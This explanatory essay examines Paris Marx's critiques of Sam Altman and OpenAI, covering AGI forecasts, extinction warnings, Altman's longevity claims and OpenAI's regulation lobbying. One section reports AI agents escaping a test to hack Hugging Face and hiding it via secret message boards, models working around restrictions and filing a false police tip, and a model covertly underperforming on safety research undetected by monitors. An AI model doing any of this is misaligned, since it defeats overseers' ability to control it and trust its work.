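# Paris Marx's critiques of Sam Altman and OpenAI

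## Who is Paris Marx, and what is his complaint about OpenAI?

Paris Marx is a Canadian technology critic who writes the newsletter Disconnect and hosts the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. He has also written the books *Road to Nowhere* (2022), about Silicon Valley's plans for transportation, and *Hyperscale* (2026), about the data centers behind the AI boom. Since 2023 he has written repeatedly about OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman talks about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or exceed people at most intellectual work, and has warned that it could threaten humanity's existence. Marx thinks that both the promise of AGI and the warning about it serve OpenAI's business. Their disagreement is hard to settle partly because there is no agreed test for AGI.

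### From driverless cars to data centers

Marx started writing around 2015, about Uber and other tech-industry schemes for cities. He then took a master's degree in geography at McGill University, with a thesis on the industry's transportation proposals that he turned into *Road to Nowhere*. In an interview about the book, DigiLabour's *The future of transportation beyond Silicon Valley* (2022), he discussed self-driving cars, which companies had promised would end congestion and road deaths. Marx said executives wanted to believe this and benefited from believing it, while the promise of a technical fix delayed action on the problems themselves. Meanwhile, people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were labeling the cars' data for very low pay, out of passengers' sight. Much of his later case against Altman makes the same argument about AGI.

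Marx's podcast, *Tech Won't Save Us*, began in April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown. It is openly left-wing, has a new guest each week, and takes its inspiration from the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. In 2024 Marx used it for *Data Vampires*, a four-part series on data centers that grew into his second book, *Hyperscale*, published on October 20, 2026. His British publisher, Profile, puts the podcast's audience at about 25,000 listeners an episode. That makes him well known among critics of the industry, though his reach is small compared with that of the companies he writes about.

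In all of this work, Marx assumes that nobody can judge a technology properly without asking who owns it and who profits from it. He told DigiLabour that capital shapes technologies and the companies that build them. He disagreed with a view common on the left, that technology is a neutral tool that a better economic system could take over and put to better use. He accepts that for some technologies, but he thinks others have politics built into them and that a socialist government that inherited them would have to take them apart. He added that he is not against technology as such, and he credits it with longer lives, among other things.

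In AI, Marx applies this premise to the firms that sell computing power. In Bleyer-Simon and Marx's *Glimpses Into Another Tech* (2025), an interview for the Green European Journal, he argued that Amazon, Microsoft and Google must show shareholders that their cloud businesses grow every year, so they push products that need more computation, whether or not those products improve anyone's life. Generative AI, which produces text, images and video, needs a lot of it. On this view, a chatbot is partly a way to sell server time, and the question is whether its benefits justify the electricity, water and minerals it uses.

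This is a reasonable way to decide which claims to check, but a forecast may be right even if it benefits the company making it. To show that Altman is wrong about AGI, Marx needs technical arguments as well as financial ones, and to show that Altman is being calculating, he needs evidence about motive. Some people in the industry think Marx assumes the worst too readily. He quotes one of them, the investor Jason Calacanis, on his newsletter's welcome page: "Too cynical. Far, far too cynical."

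### OpenAI before November 2023

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others launched OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, with backers promising $1 billion. Its stated purpose was to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Marx retold this history in Disconnect on November 20, 2023, focusing on money. Musk left the board in February 2018. The public reason was a conflict of interest with Tesla's work on self-driving cars, but later reporting revealed that he had also tried to take over OpenAI and that the other founders had refused. He then stopped his payments, leaving OpenAI $900 million short of what he had promised as its server bills were rising.

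In 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit subsidiary, which could pay investors returns only up to a fixed limit, and Altman became chief executive. That July Microsoft invested $1 billion, and in return OpenAI made Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, its exclusive supplier of computing. They extended the partnership in 2021. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a further $10 billion investment. By November 2023 ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users, according to Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, and OpenAI had over $1 billion in revenue.

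How could a nonprofit board control a company that other people were paying for? Buying shares in an ordinary company usually brings two things at once, a claim on the profits and a vote on who runs the place. OpenAI separated them:

1. Investors put money into the subsidiary and received a claim on its profits, up to the cap.
2. They did not receive votes on the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary.
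3. The nonprofit's directors appointed the chief executive and could dismiss him. Their duty was to the mission, and they had no shareholders to answer to.
4. The subsidiary's terms warned investors about all this in advance. Stratechery quotes them: the mission takes precedence over profit, the company "may never make a profit", and it may put all its cash back into research without owing its investors anything.

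Microsoft invested on these terms and had no seat on the board. People call this arrangement nonprofit control of OpenAI, and the directors relied on it when they dismissed Altman in November 2023.

Legal control of this kind has practical limits. A board can remove a chief executive, but it can't make employees stay or easily replace the one company that supplies its servers. Marx also cites reporting by the news site Semafor that Microsoft had paid out little of the $10 billion by the time of the firing. A company still waiting for most of its largest investment has good reason to care what the investor thinks, even if its legal documents give the investor no control.

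Marx is more interested in what Microsoft got out of the deal. AI tools need a lot of computing, so the partnership gave customers a reason to choose Azure over Amazon's or Google's cloud. It also let Microsoft spread AI through its products while looking like one partner among several. Marx thinks this kept competition authorities from paying attention, which he infers from their having been busy with Amazon, Meta and Google. In Disconnect, he reports that Azure revenue rose 29 percent in a year and that capital spending reached $11.2 billion in a single quarter, on course for more than $44 billion over the fiscal year, with a lot of it going into data centers. These figures show how much Microsoft stood to gain from demand for AI, but not that it created the demand or misled anyone about the technology.

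### Two kinds of capture

Critics of OpenAI often use the word "capture", and they use it for two different things.

Regulatory capture occurs when public rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. In the textbook case, an established company asks the government to create a barrier to entry by requiring a license. The company can afford the lawyers and the testing but a newcomer can't, so a rule made in the public's name protects the company from competition. Econlib's *Beware Calls for AI Regulation* makes this charge against OpenAI over the licensing agency that Altman proposed to the US Senate in 2023. Econlib is a free-market site and urges wariness of new rules, which is nearly the opposite of what Marx wants. Capture can also happen less directly, when officials write no rule in a company's favor but adopt its idea of what the danger is and leave alone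 whatever that idea omits.

Capture of company governance occurs when a body set up to hold a company to its mission comes to serve the company's executives or investors. This stretches the first term by treating a board as a kind of private regulator. OpenAI's nonprofit board fits that description unusually well, because the founders gave it the job of putting the mission ahead of investors' returns.

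Marx hardly uses the word "capture." In the November 2023 essay it appears only in phrases about Microsoft capturing market share, and it does not appear in his October 2025 essay on Altman and generative AI or in the Green European Journal interview. He comes close to the idea in the interview, where he told Bleyer-Simon that tech billionaires try to get parties elected that will spare them strict regulation, taxes and antitrust cases. That complaint is about companies escaping rules, while textbook capture involves companies obtaining rules that suit them. Others can summarize his view as "capture," but the term fits the less direct route much better than the textbook one. Evidence that Altman wanted licenses to shut out rivals would support Econlib's argument, but would not by itself support Marx's argument that governments have been paying attention to the wrong things.

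### The evidence, and the case in three claims

Marx has set out his view of OpenAI over several years and in several formats, of which the essays he signed are the best evidence of what he thinks. The November 2023 essay was published three days after Altman's dismissal, before the dispute was over. *Geoffrey Hinton's misguided views on AI* (2024) is about the Nobel laureate who warns that AI may threaten human survival, and *Generative AI is a societal disaster* appeared in Disconnect in October 2025.

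Marx also writes short newsletter notes, such as the *Roundup* on an OpenAI funding round. In the one-line summary of a piece on Altman in the same archive, Marx complains that Altman wants ten more years of life and doesn't care that the poor die 15 years earlier than the rich. The summary is good evidence of Marx's attitude to Altman, but it contains no argument to test.

The podcast needs the most care in attributing views to Marx, because guests do much of the talking. When he covered Altman's firing, in Tech Won't Save Us' *The Fight Over the Future of OpenAI*, his guest was Mike Isaac, a New York Times reporter. He also interviewed the reporter Julia Black for an episode called "Sam Altman's Self-Serving AGI Future", released as Tech Won't Save Us' *Patreon Preview*. That title could summarize his whole position, but it doesn't show which of the arguments are his and which are Black's.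 *Data Vampires* mixes Marx's words with other people's. Its last episode, which he reissued as Marx's *Data Vampires Redux* (2026), draws on Altman's essay "The Merge" and on interviews with four people, including Black. When another journalist interviews Marx, the words are plainly his own.

Taken together, these texts make three claims:

1. Altman's talk about AGI, including his talk about its dangers, serves his own and OpenAI's interests.
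2. Officials have been too ready to believe it, so they worry about an imagined future and neglect present harms, the damage AI does now to workers, to people subject to automated decisions, or through its use of energy and water.
3. Commercial power decides who governs OpenAI, and the nonprofit's legal authority counts for much less.

He is bluntest about the first. In the October 2025 essay he calls the warning about human extinction "a calculated move" by an industry that knew critics were coming and wanted to choose the criticism itself. In the same essay he writes that tech executives want to believe a computer can replicate human thought, partly because they hope to merge with machines and live forever. Both descriptions can be true of one person, so "self-serving" should not be read as "insincere". The motive also doesn't apply to everyone who gives the warning. Hinton resigned from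 Google in 2023 and has no company to promote, and Marx thinks he mistakes fluent text for understanding.

The second claim could be true even if the first were false, since a sincere warning can also misdirect governments. Marx has made this claim consistently. In November 2023 he wrote that officials were "too quick to buy the narratives of AI CEOs". Two years later, in Disconnect, he wrote that governments were chasing a "red herring" while a deepfake video showing the leading candidate withdrawing spread days before Ireland's presidential election. In October 2026 he told Democracy Now!, in *Hyperscale* (2026), that talk of AI models deciding to wipe out humanity was "a mix of science fiction and delusion" and a very effective distraction. The claim needs evidence that attention to one danger reduced attention to the other, since a government can in principle work on both.

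The third claim doesn't depend on AGI, so someone who thinks Altman is entirely right about the technology could still accept it. It also has the least support in Marx's own words. In a November 2023 essay, he wrote that he "really didn't care about the boardroom intrigue" until Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman, and most of the essay is about cloud revenue and data centers. He comes closest to the claim when he says that Microsoft had "some influence over OpenAI without even having a board seat", which is much weaker than saying that Microsoft decided who sat on the board.

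## Why does Marx reject Altman's claims about AGI, its dangers and its benefits?

Marx's first claim, that Altman's talk about AGI serves OpenAI's interests, depends on several others that he has made in different essays. Put in order, they are:

1. AGI does not exist, and the methods behind ChatGPT will not produce it.
2. A machine that turns on humanity is therefore science fiction.
3. The promised benefits, such as longer lives, depend mainly on political choices that no AI product can replace.
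4. OpenAI gains from both the fear and the promise, because they make its products look powerful and draw attention away from the harm those products do now.

If AGI turns out to be possible after all, its dangers would no longer be science fiction and its benefits would be harder to dismiss. OpenAI would gain from talk about AGI whether or not it is possible.

### Fluent text and checked proofs

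In his November 2023 Disconnect essay, Marx wrote that OpenAI was founded on a "conspiratorial" belief that computers are about to overtake humans and might then oppress us "or turn us into paperclips or something silly like that". The paperclips come from a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth, including people. "Conspiratorial" is an odd word for this belief, since the founders stated it openly and accused nobody of a plot. In a footnote, Marx added, without giving reasons there, that AGI does not exist and that the current wave of AI will not deliver it.

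Marx gave some reasons a year later, in his piece on Geoffrey Hinton, which first ran in the Toronto Star. He begins with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. ELIZA didn't understand anything people typed, but they wanted to believe it did, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the habit of projecting human traits onto software and so overrating it.

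Marx sides with the researchers who think Hinton has fallen for this. According to Marx, Hinton reasons that artificial neural networks must work like the brains that inspired them, so ChatGPT already has some understanding, which will grow until it exceeds ours. Marx cites Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who objects that Hinton and others confuse a chatbot's ability to produce text with meaning behind the text. Marx also quotes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who called the technology "autocomplete on steroids".

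The ELIZA effect is a good reason to distrust the impression a chatbot makes in conversation, but it is not evidence that machines aren't intelligent. To show that, we need tests whose results don't depend on anyone's impression.

Mathematics has such tests, because a program called a proof assistant can check every step of an argument. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI refutation, with a machine-checked proof, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow recounted this in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026). The same day, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted that proof in "Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum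 Yang-Mills Theory" (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026).

Progress in research work is less even. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier", OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that in October its agents finished, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

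These results seriously weaken the explanation in the Hinton piece. A proof assistant rejects a false proof however fluent the prose, so the ELIZA effect can't account for the mathematics. Bender may still be right that the systems mean nothing by what they write, but if so, a system can do original mathematics without meaning anything, and the argument from meaning is no longer much of a guide to what AI will be able to do. The 2023 forecast also looks much weaker, though nobody has refuted it, since AGI would have to match people at most intellectual work and OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of those research tasks.

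Bender has not conceded. In *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' near?"), published in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review in September 2026, she and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that the mathematical results announced that summer were less novel than they looked. The experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof similarly complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. That complaint is fair, but the proof is still new and correct.

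### Ten more healthy years

In "Sam Altman doesn't care about you", Marx challenges the promised benefits of AI and says Altman doesn't care that the poor die younger. The essay dates from 2024, probably August, judging by its place in the newsletter's archive. It is the clearest example of Marx drawing a conclusion about Altman from facts about society.

The Disconnect essay starts from Melia Russell and Julia Black's April 2023 Business Insider profile of Altman. He told them that he was not trying to achieve immortality but wanted to "give people another 10 years of healthy, vigorous life", and he saw his work on AI as central to that. Marx notes that Altman had also invested in an embryo-screening company and in another that hoped to reverse signs of aging with saltwater and a liver protein, and had paid to have his brain frozen in case someone could one day upload it to a computer.

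Marx answers with public health statistics. In 1980 Americans lived about as long as people in comparable rich countries, and the United States spent only slightly more per person on health care. By 2022 it spent far more, and its life expectancy was 77.5 years against an average of 82.2 in those countries. The gaps inside the United States are larger still. Marx takes them from a 2016 study in the Journal of the American Medical Association:

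| Life expectancy in the United States | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the richest 1% and the poorest 1% | 14.6 years | 10.1 years |
| Gain of the richest 5% over the previous 15 years | 2.34 years | 2.91 years |
| Gain of the poorest over the same period | 0.32 years | 0.04 years |

Marx blames shorter lives on opioids, poor access to health care, guns and car crashes, and sees inequality as the underlying cause. He writes that none of these problems is technological, so no AI platform will significantly reduce them. He argues that someone serious about adding ten years to people's lives would work on policy, and concludes that Altman "really wants" a longer life for himself and his wealthy circle.

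The figures support part of this. People in other rich countries live longer, and those countries spend less, so Americans could live longer without any new invention. But matching those countries would add 4.7 years to the average American life, less than half of the ten years Altman talks about. His ten years would also be healthy ones, which life expectancy doesn't measure, and people in countries that already have good health policy would want them too. Policy changes look much better for the poorest American men, who would gain more than ten years if the whole gap between them and richer men were closed. But some of that gap exists because illness makes people poor, and redistribution alone would not close that part.

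The table doesn't show that medical research is useless, and Marx concedes that new technologies have lengthened lives in the past. A sympathetic post on the blog Pixel Envy, which reuses the essay's title, *Sam Altman Does Not Care About You*, argues the point more carefully. It connects the essay to the writer Evgeny Morozov's idea of "solutionism", the habit of offering products where proven public policies exist. It accepts that new technology may have a role, and claims only that "biohacking" will lengthen most people's lives less than universal health care will. Marx could also have made more of the last two rows of his data. If the rich gained more than two years while the poor gained almost nothing, a new treatment for aging might well reach the rich first.

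The conclusion about Altman's motive is the weakest step in Marx's argument. National statistics can't show what one man wants, and a person may pay for research because he thinks he can add something there. In October 2025 Altman told Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer, that he didn't want to live forever, and Windows Central quotes him as saying "Forever seems like a long time". His answer counts against Marx's statement the same month that tech executives hope to merge with machines and live forever, but it is hard to reconcile with his payment for brain freezing.

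Black was later the guest on the Tech Won't Save Us episode "Sam Altman's Self-Serving AGI Future". Marx makes the same judgment in the title of another Disconnect essay, "Sam Altman's self-serving vision of the future".

### Is the extinction warning a sales pitch?

Marx returned to the dangers of AI in September 2026, after weeks of alarming news. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, posted on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill humanity. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the post had over 150 million views two days later. On September 25, in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, Marx (2026) compared such warnings to HAL 9000 and *The Terminator*. He argued that they "conveniently" make chatbots appear far more capable than they are, and that they move talk of regulation away from tangible harm to futures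 "that will never come into being in the first place". Richard Seymour had argued much the same nine days earlier, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He wrote that when insiders say their products could end humanity, they mean their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

A company can profit from fear of a real danger, as vaccine makers do when people worry about disease. Altman's record also doesn't fully fit the theory that his warnings are a sales pitch. Months before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and so before it had anything to sell, he was already saying in public that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. He may have found the fear useful later, but he didn't invent it to deflect critics of ChatGPT. In July 2025 he was still expressing it in a vaguer form, "No one knows what happens next", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported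 in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*.

Others who share the worry have less to gain, or nothing. They include Hinton, and Coxon, who quit his job. In a 2022 survey, nearly half of machine learning researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He has an interest in the matter because he works for a competitor of OpenAI, but people rarely say this about their own products. Futrelle (2026) quotes him in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, the left-wing magazine that partners with Marx's podcast. Futrelle recommends being afraid and regulating aggressively.

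In October 2025, Marx wrote in Disconnect that many people in the industry were already "primed to believe" the warning about AGI, so their sincerity is little evidence that it is true. He has a point, because a whole profession can share a mistake. But skeptics can share one too, so the number of people who believe the warning doesn't settle whether it is right.

Marx also attributes the worry to longtermism, which he describes as the view that people a million years from now matter as much as people alive today. In "Sam Altman's anti-human worldview", a Disconnect essay from February 2026, he argued that this philosophy lets billionaires excuse harm to millions now for the sake of "post-humans" in computer simulations. Some people in the industry may think that way, but Hubinger's estimate doesn't depend on longtermism, because if AI might kill everyone within ten years, it threatens people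 alive today.

Marx contrasts the imagined danger of AGI with a real case of harm involving ChatGPT. On February 10, 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, including five students and a teacher. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier, after an automated system flagged violent scenarios. Marx cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated what to do and some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. In September, Mother Jones reported that the shooter had opened a second account and used ChatGPT for months to plan the attack. British Columbia and dozens of victims and relatives have sued OpenAI.

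Marx writes that OpenAI could have stopped the shooting. Nobody can know that, since the police would have had to act on a report in time. The narrower point that OpenAI had a warning about a real user and didn't pass it on is easier to defend. Marx also thinks OpenAI withheld the warning partly because "safety" at the company means preventing a future AGI from destroying us. That is his guess, and nothing in the reporting he cites connects the decision to worries about AGI.

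### Misbehavior that has already happened

Marx considers an AI that breaks free of its developers plainly a fantasy, but something like it had already happened on a small scale when he wrote that. In late July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped its control during a test and hacked the site of Hugging Face, a tech company. An outside investigation later found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up, using secret message boards they had built. Futrelle notes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence.

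More reports followed Marx's post. On October 9, Anthropic's "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026) described actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (October 2026) reported that one Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal.

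OpenAI's report "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 4, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's performance on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when OpenAI presented it as research on making AI more capable. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the underperformance.

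These incidents undermine Marx's division between real present harm and imaginary future harm. The argument for taking extinction risk seriously depends on AI systems acting against their developers' intentions and sometimes concealing it, which some now do. Even Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, lists a "deluge of hacks" alongside deepfakes and phishing in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026). The incidents don't show that AI will wipe out humanity, or that a model is sentient or wants anything, but the argument doesn't depend on sentience.

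The reports are also hard to explain as advertising. An essay in Scientific American accuses AI labs of supporting their claims of existential risk with "pseudoscientific research reports". That criticism has some merit when applied to speculation, but much less when applied to a record of what a model did on a police website. Few customers will want a model that quietly does worse work without its maker's monitors detecting it. If every disclosure counts as marketing, no evidence could count against the claim that the reports are advertising.

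One part of the skeptics' case is persuasive. Gebru and Bender object to the phrase "runaway model" because it shifts the blame from the company to its product, and they attribute the summer's hacking to poor security. Anthropic's response is consistent with that view, since it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, which it could have done earlier. Marx's demand that companies answer for what their systems do applies to these incidents as much as to Tumbler Ridge.

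### What reporters repeat

Marx holds the press partly responsible for Altman's credibility. In April 2026, after The New Yorker published a critical profile of Altman, Marx discussed the problem with freelance reporter Karl Bode in the Tech Won't Save Us podcast episode *The Problem with "CEO Said a Thing" Journalism*. The title uses Bode's phrase for articles that repeat an executive's claim without context or an outside expert's view. Bode thinks rich owners have turned much of the media into an extension of marketing.

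Marx agreed and gave more ordinary reasons. Newsrooms have less money and need many articles for search engines. Some reporters want the grand promises to come true, and others are afraid to call a claim false in case the executive delivers this time. Marx's main complaint was that reporters take executives seriously when they say AGI is around the corner, but pay less attention to the growing number of studies on critical thinking and mental health. He joked that Anthropic makes announcements about thinking machines "because they asked it whether it can think and it told them yes".

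Six months later, Anthropic was publishing accounts of what its models had done, and the joke no longer fitted them. Bode's remedy still seems sound, but it won't always favor the skeptics. A reporter who called outside experts about the Yang–Mills proof would have learned it was correct.

Marx had already had a similar argument with Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer. In December 2024, Newton attacked AI skeptics for taking comfort in the idea that AI is fake when, he argued, the evidence suggested it was real and dangerous. Marx replied under the headline *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, calling Newton's piece a "diatribe" that illustrated a broader problem in tech journalism. Events since then have supported Newton's view of AI's capabilities. His criticism applies less to Marx's list of harms, because a chatbot has to work fairly well to draw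 people into dependence, as does a video generator to fool voters.

### Hype or power?

Some of Marx's allies on the left think that exposing hype is the wrong task. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't. Calling something hype is therefore a technical claim, and they think the important questions are political. One habit they criticize is "declaring AI doomerism advertising", which is close to Marx's argument. They do agree with him that the marketing is full of falsehoods and that correcting them matters.

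One of their examples is the US State Department's use of AI to find foreign students whose visas it can cancel over their speech. The software will flag some of the wrong people. If the aim is to frighten everyone into silence, those errors help, so proving the tool inaccurate doesn't counter that aim. Another example is wages. An AI that can't match an employer's staff can still lower their pay if it is good enough to make the threat of replacement believable, because workers who believe the threat will accept less. Green (2026) takes a similar position in *Deconstructing AI Hype*. He argues that hype does harm by concentrating power and resources in the AI industry, whether or not it describes the technology accurately, and he wants people to organize against that concentration instead of just learning to spot false claims.

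Marx is closer to these writers than his jokes about science fiction suggest, because he too begins by asking who owns a technology and who profits from it. But he ties that question to a forecast that AGI will not come, and the results of 2026 have weakened that forecast more than any other part of his critique. His argument doesn't need the forecast, because if AI can do half of a researcher's shorter tasks, the companies that own it have more power over workers than they would if it were a fraud.

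## Why does Marx distrust Altman's calls for regulation?

Altman has asked governments to regulate AI since 2023, and Marx thinks officials trusted him and other AI executives too readily. In his November 2023 Disconnect essay, Marx wrote that interest in AI regulation would probably fade as the hype died down, just as pressure for crypto regulation had weakened when the crypto bubble burst. He thought this was already starting to happen.

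Neither that essay nor Marx's October 2025 essay mentions Altman's May 2023 US Senate testimony or the world tour that followed. Marx came closer to the subject in his 2024 essay on Altman and longer lives. In a passage quoted in *Sam Altman Does Not Care About You*, he wrote that when tech billionaires talk about innovation, they mean letting companies deploy whatever they want "with little regulation".

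Marx discussed the subject with Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, in *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, an episode of Tech Won't Save Us that The Nation published on January 18, 2024. The show notes list "how AI companies have shaped regulation" as a topic and link to reporting on OpenAI's lobbying in Europe, but they don't separate Gebru's views from Marx's. Marx probably agreed with the title, since it matches what he had written two months earlier.

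### How asking for rules could help a company avoid them

Marx's suspicion makes most sense as an argument in three steps:

1. An executive warns about future AI systems and asks the government to regulate those. This costs the company little, because the rules wouldn't cover what it sells today.
2. The warning makes the executive look responsible and well informed, so officials consult him when they draft rules.
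3. When officials propose binding duties on current products, the company uses that access to argue against them.

The first step comes from Marx himself, who wrote in September 2026 that politicians had been "far too happy" to follow the industry's story. Above that remark he placed a picture of Altman at the UN Security Council. The other two steps explain how the distraction would work. Critics who share his view cite the industry's voluntary commitments on AI risk as an example. According to the Scientific American essay, these commitments hinted at an apocalypse instead of addressing real dangers.

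Econlib had earlier worried that Altman wanted licenses to shut out smaller rivals. Marx instead thinks OpenAI wants to be part of the discussion so that it can put off regulation, and would be happy if no rule came of it. OpenAI should keep asking for licenses if Econlib is right, but should lose interest once the threat of regulation recedes if Marx is right.

Marx also has an explanation for weak rules that doesn't depend on the extinction warning. In Disconnect in October 2025, he wrote that governments were trying to appear friendly to tech investment so they could attract a small share of the trillions going into AI. A government competing for data centers has a reason to regulate their owners lightly.

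### Washington and Brussels in 2023

Altman testified on May 16, 2023. The evening before, he had dinner with dozens of lawmakers, several of whom told CNBC he had impressed them, according to an AP report in Fortune (2023). At the hearing he called government intervention "critical" and proposed licensing powerful models and testing them before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Afterward Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, called him "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes that praise but argues that the licensing plan wasn't ready.

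That September, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a closed meeting on AI and asked whether the government needed to regulate it. Fortune reported that every executive present raised a hand. Doing so did not commit them to any particular rule, and they were present while senators discussed what the rules might be.

So the second step fits Washington well, but the first less so. The introductory remarks in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) were about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and inequality, and Blumenthal wanted companies to test their systems and disclose known risks before release. Altman's own proposal also covered the near term, since testing before release could have applied to OpenAI's next model. GeekWire reported that he also wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. That would have spared most small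 rivals, although a startup would have needed a license just as it was catching up.

The best evidence for Marx's suspicion comes from Europe. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) uses documents obtained by TIME to show that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. In 2022 OpenAI repeatedly argued that the Act should not include its general-purpose systems, according to Today's General Counsel's *OpenAI Begged for AI Regulation and Then Lobbied to Water It Down* (2023). The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 included some of OpenAI's proposed amendments. In May, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply. He soon took this back, as Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations*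 recounts.

OpenAI was already resisting a specific law in 2022, before Altman asked the Senate for regulation, so its resistance can't be a later change of position.

The industry also had plenty of access in Brussels. A November 2023 opinion piece in Social Europe reported that 86 percent of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI that year had been with industry. For members of the European Parliament, 66 percent had been with corporate interests, up from 56 percent in 2019–22. But this access didn't guarantee that the industry would get the rules it wanted. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, responded to Altman's firing by saying that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". Fortune published his comment the day after Marx wrote that officials were too quick to believe AI executives. The Act, which the EU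 adopted in 2024, puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Marx's complaint was fair about some senators but much too broad to describe Brussels.

### Why did Altman change his position?

In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing on AI competitiveness. This time, according to a summary quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it." He said he favored "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

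Altman may have been sincere in 2023 and then given way to pressure. This explanation has some force, though it doesn't account for the lobbying of 2022. By 2025, OpenAI had more competitors and a new administration had taken office. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a "total reversal" in the federal government's stance on AI rules, with early signs in Joe Biden's last months as president. Altman would have been asking for licenses from a government that no longer wanted to issue them.

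At least part of Altman's position on regulation changed. In 2023 he proposed licenses and testing requirements, but in 2025 he was unenthusiastic even about federal standards, which are much milder. Some of the difference may be because he always supported some rules and opposed others. A company can test its own models carefully and still object to a law that requires government approval before release.

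Econlib's theory doesn't explain well why OpenAI stopped asking for licenses, since a company counting on them to keep rivals out had no obvious reason to stop. Marx's theory fits better, because OpenAI endorsed regulation in general while fighting particular rules that might soon bind it. Many companies do that, though, and it doesn't show whether Altman believed his warnings.

Some of Altman's harshest critics on this point take those dangers seriously. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, asked whether the plan was now for developers not to vet their systems at all. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, wrote about the "about-face" on the second anniversary of that hearing. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, he asked why the US government still put so much faith in Altman, who had told the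 Senate that AI could do "significant harm to the world".

That is nearly Marx's complaint about gullible officials, but Marcus and Mowshowitz object because they think the dangers are serious and Altman has stopped supporting protection against them. His reversal is a reason to trust him less, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### What OpenAI offered in 2026

OpenAI's policy blueprint of April 2026 dealt mostly with the economy. One section, "The Right to AI", called for making a basic level of AI broadly available, including through free or cheap access. The New Republic pointed out that calling AI an economic necessity is also a good way to win paying subscribers, and doubted that the industry's lobbyists would work hard for the plan's social programs. That criticism is reasonable, but it concerns self-interest. A plan about jobs and access hardly distracts from the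 present.

In October Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that he and OpenAI's rival Anthropic still disagree over regulation. *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?* (Aronoff, 2026) objects less to the remark than to how far Altman dominates the conversation, and Marx would surely agree.

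A limit on how capable AI may become would be a harder case for Marx's theory. In some ways, he would expect an AI company to favor such a limit, because it would apply to future systems and do nothing about deepfakes or electricity bills. But a limit that worked would be expensive for OpenAI, which earns money by selling more capable models. If the company accepted outside checks and delayed a model because of them, the limit would be hard to dismiss as a diversion. Marx's reading would look right, though, if AI companies settled for a measure they could easily game.

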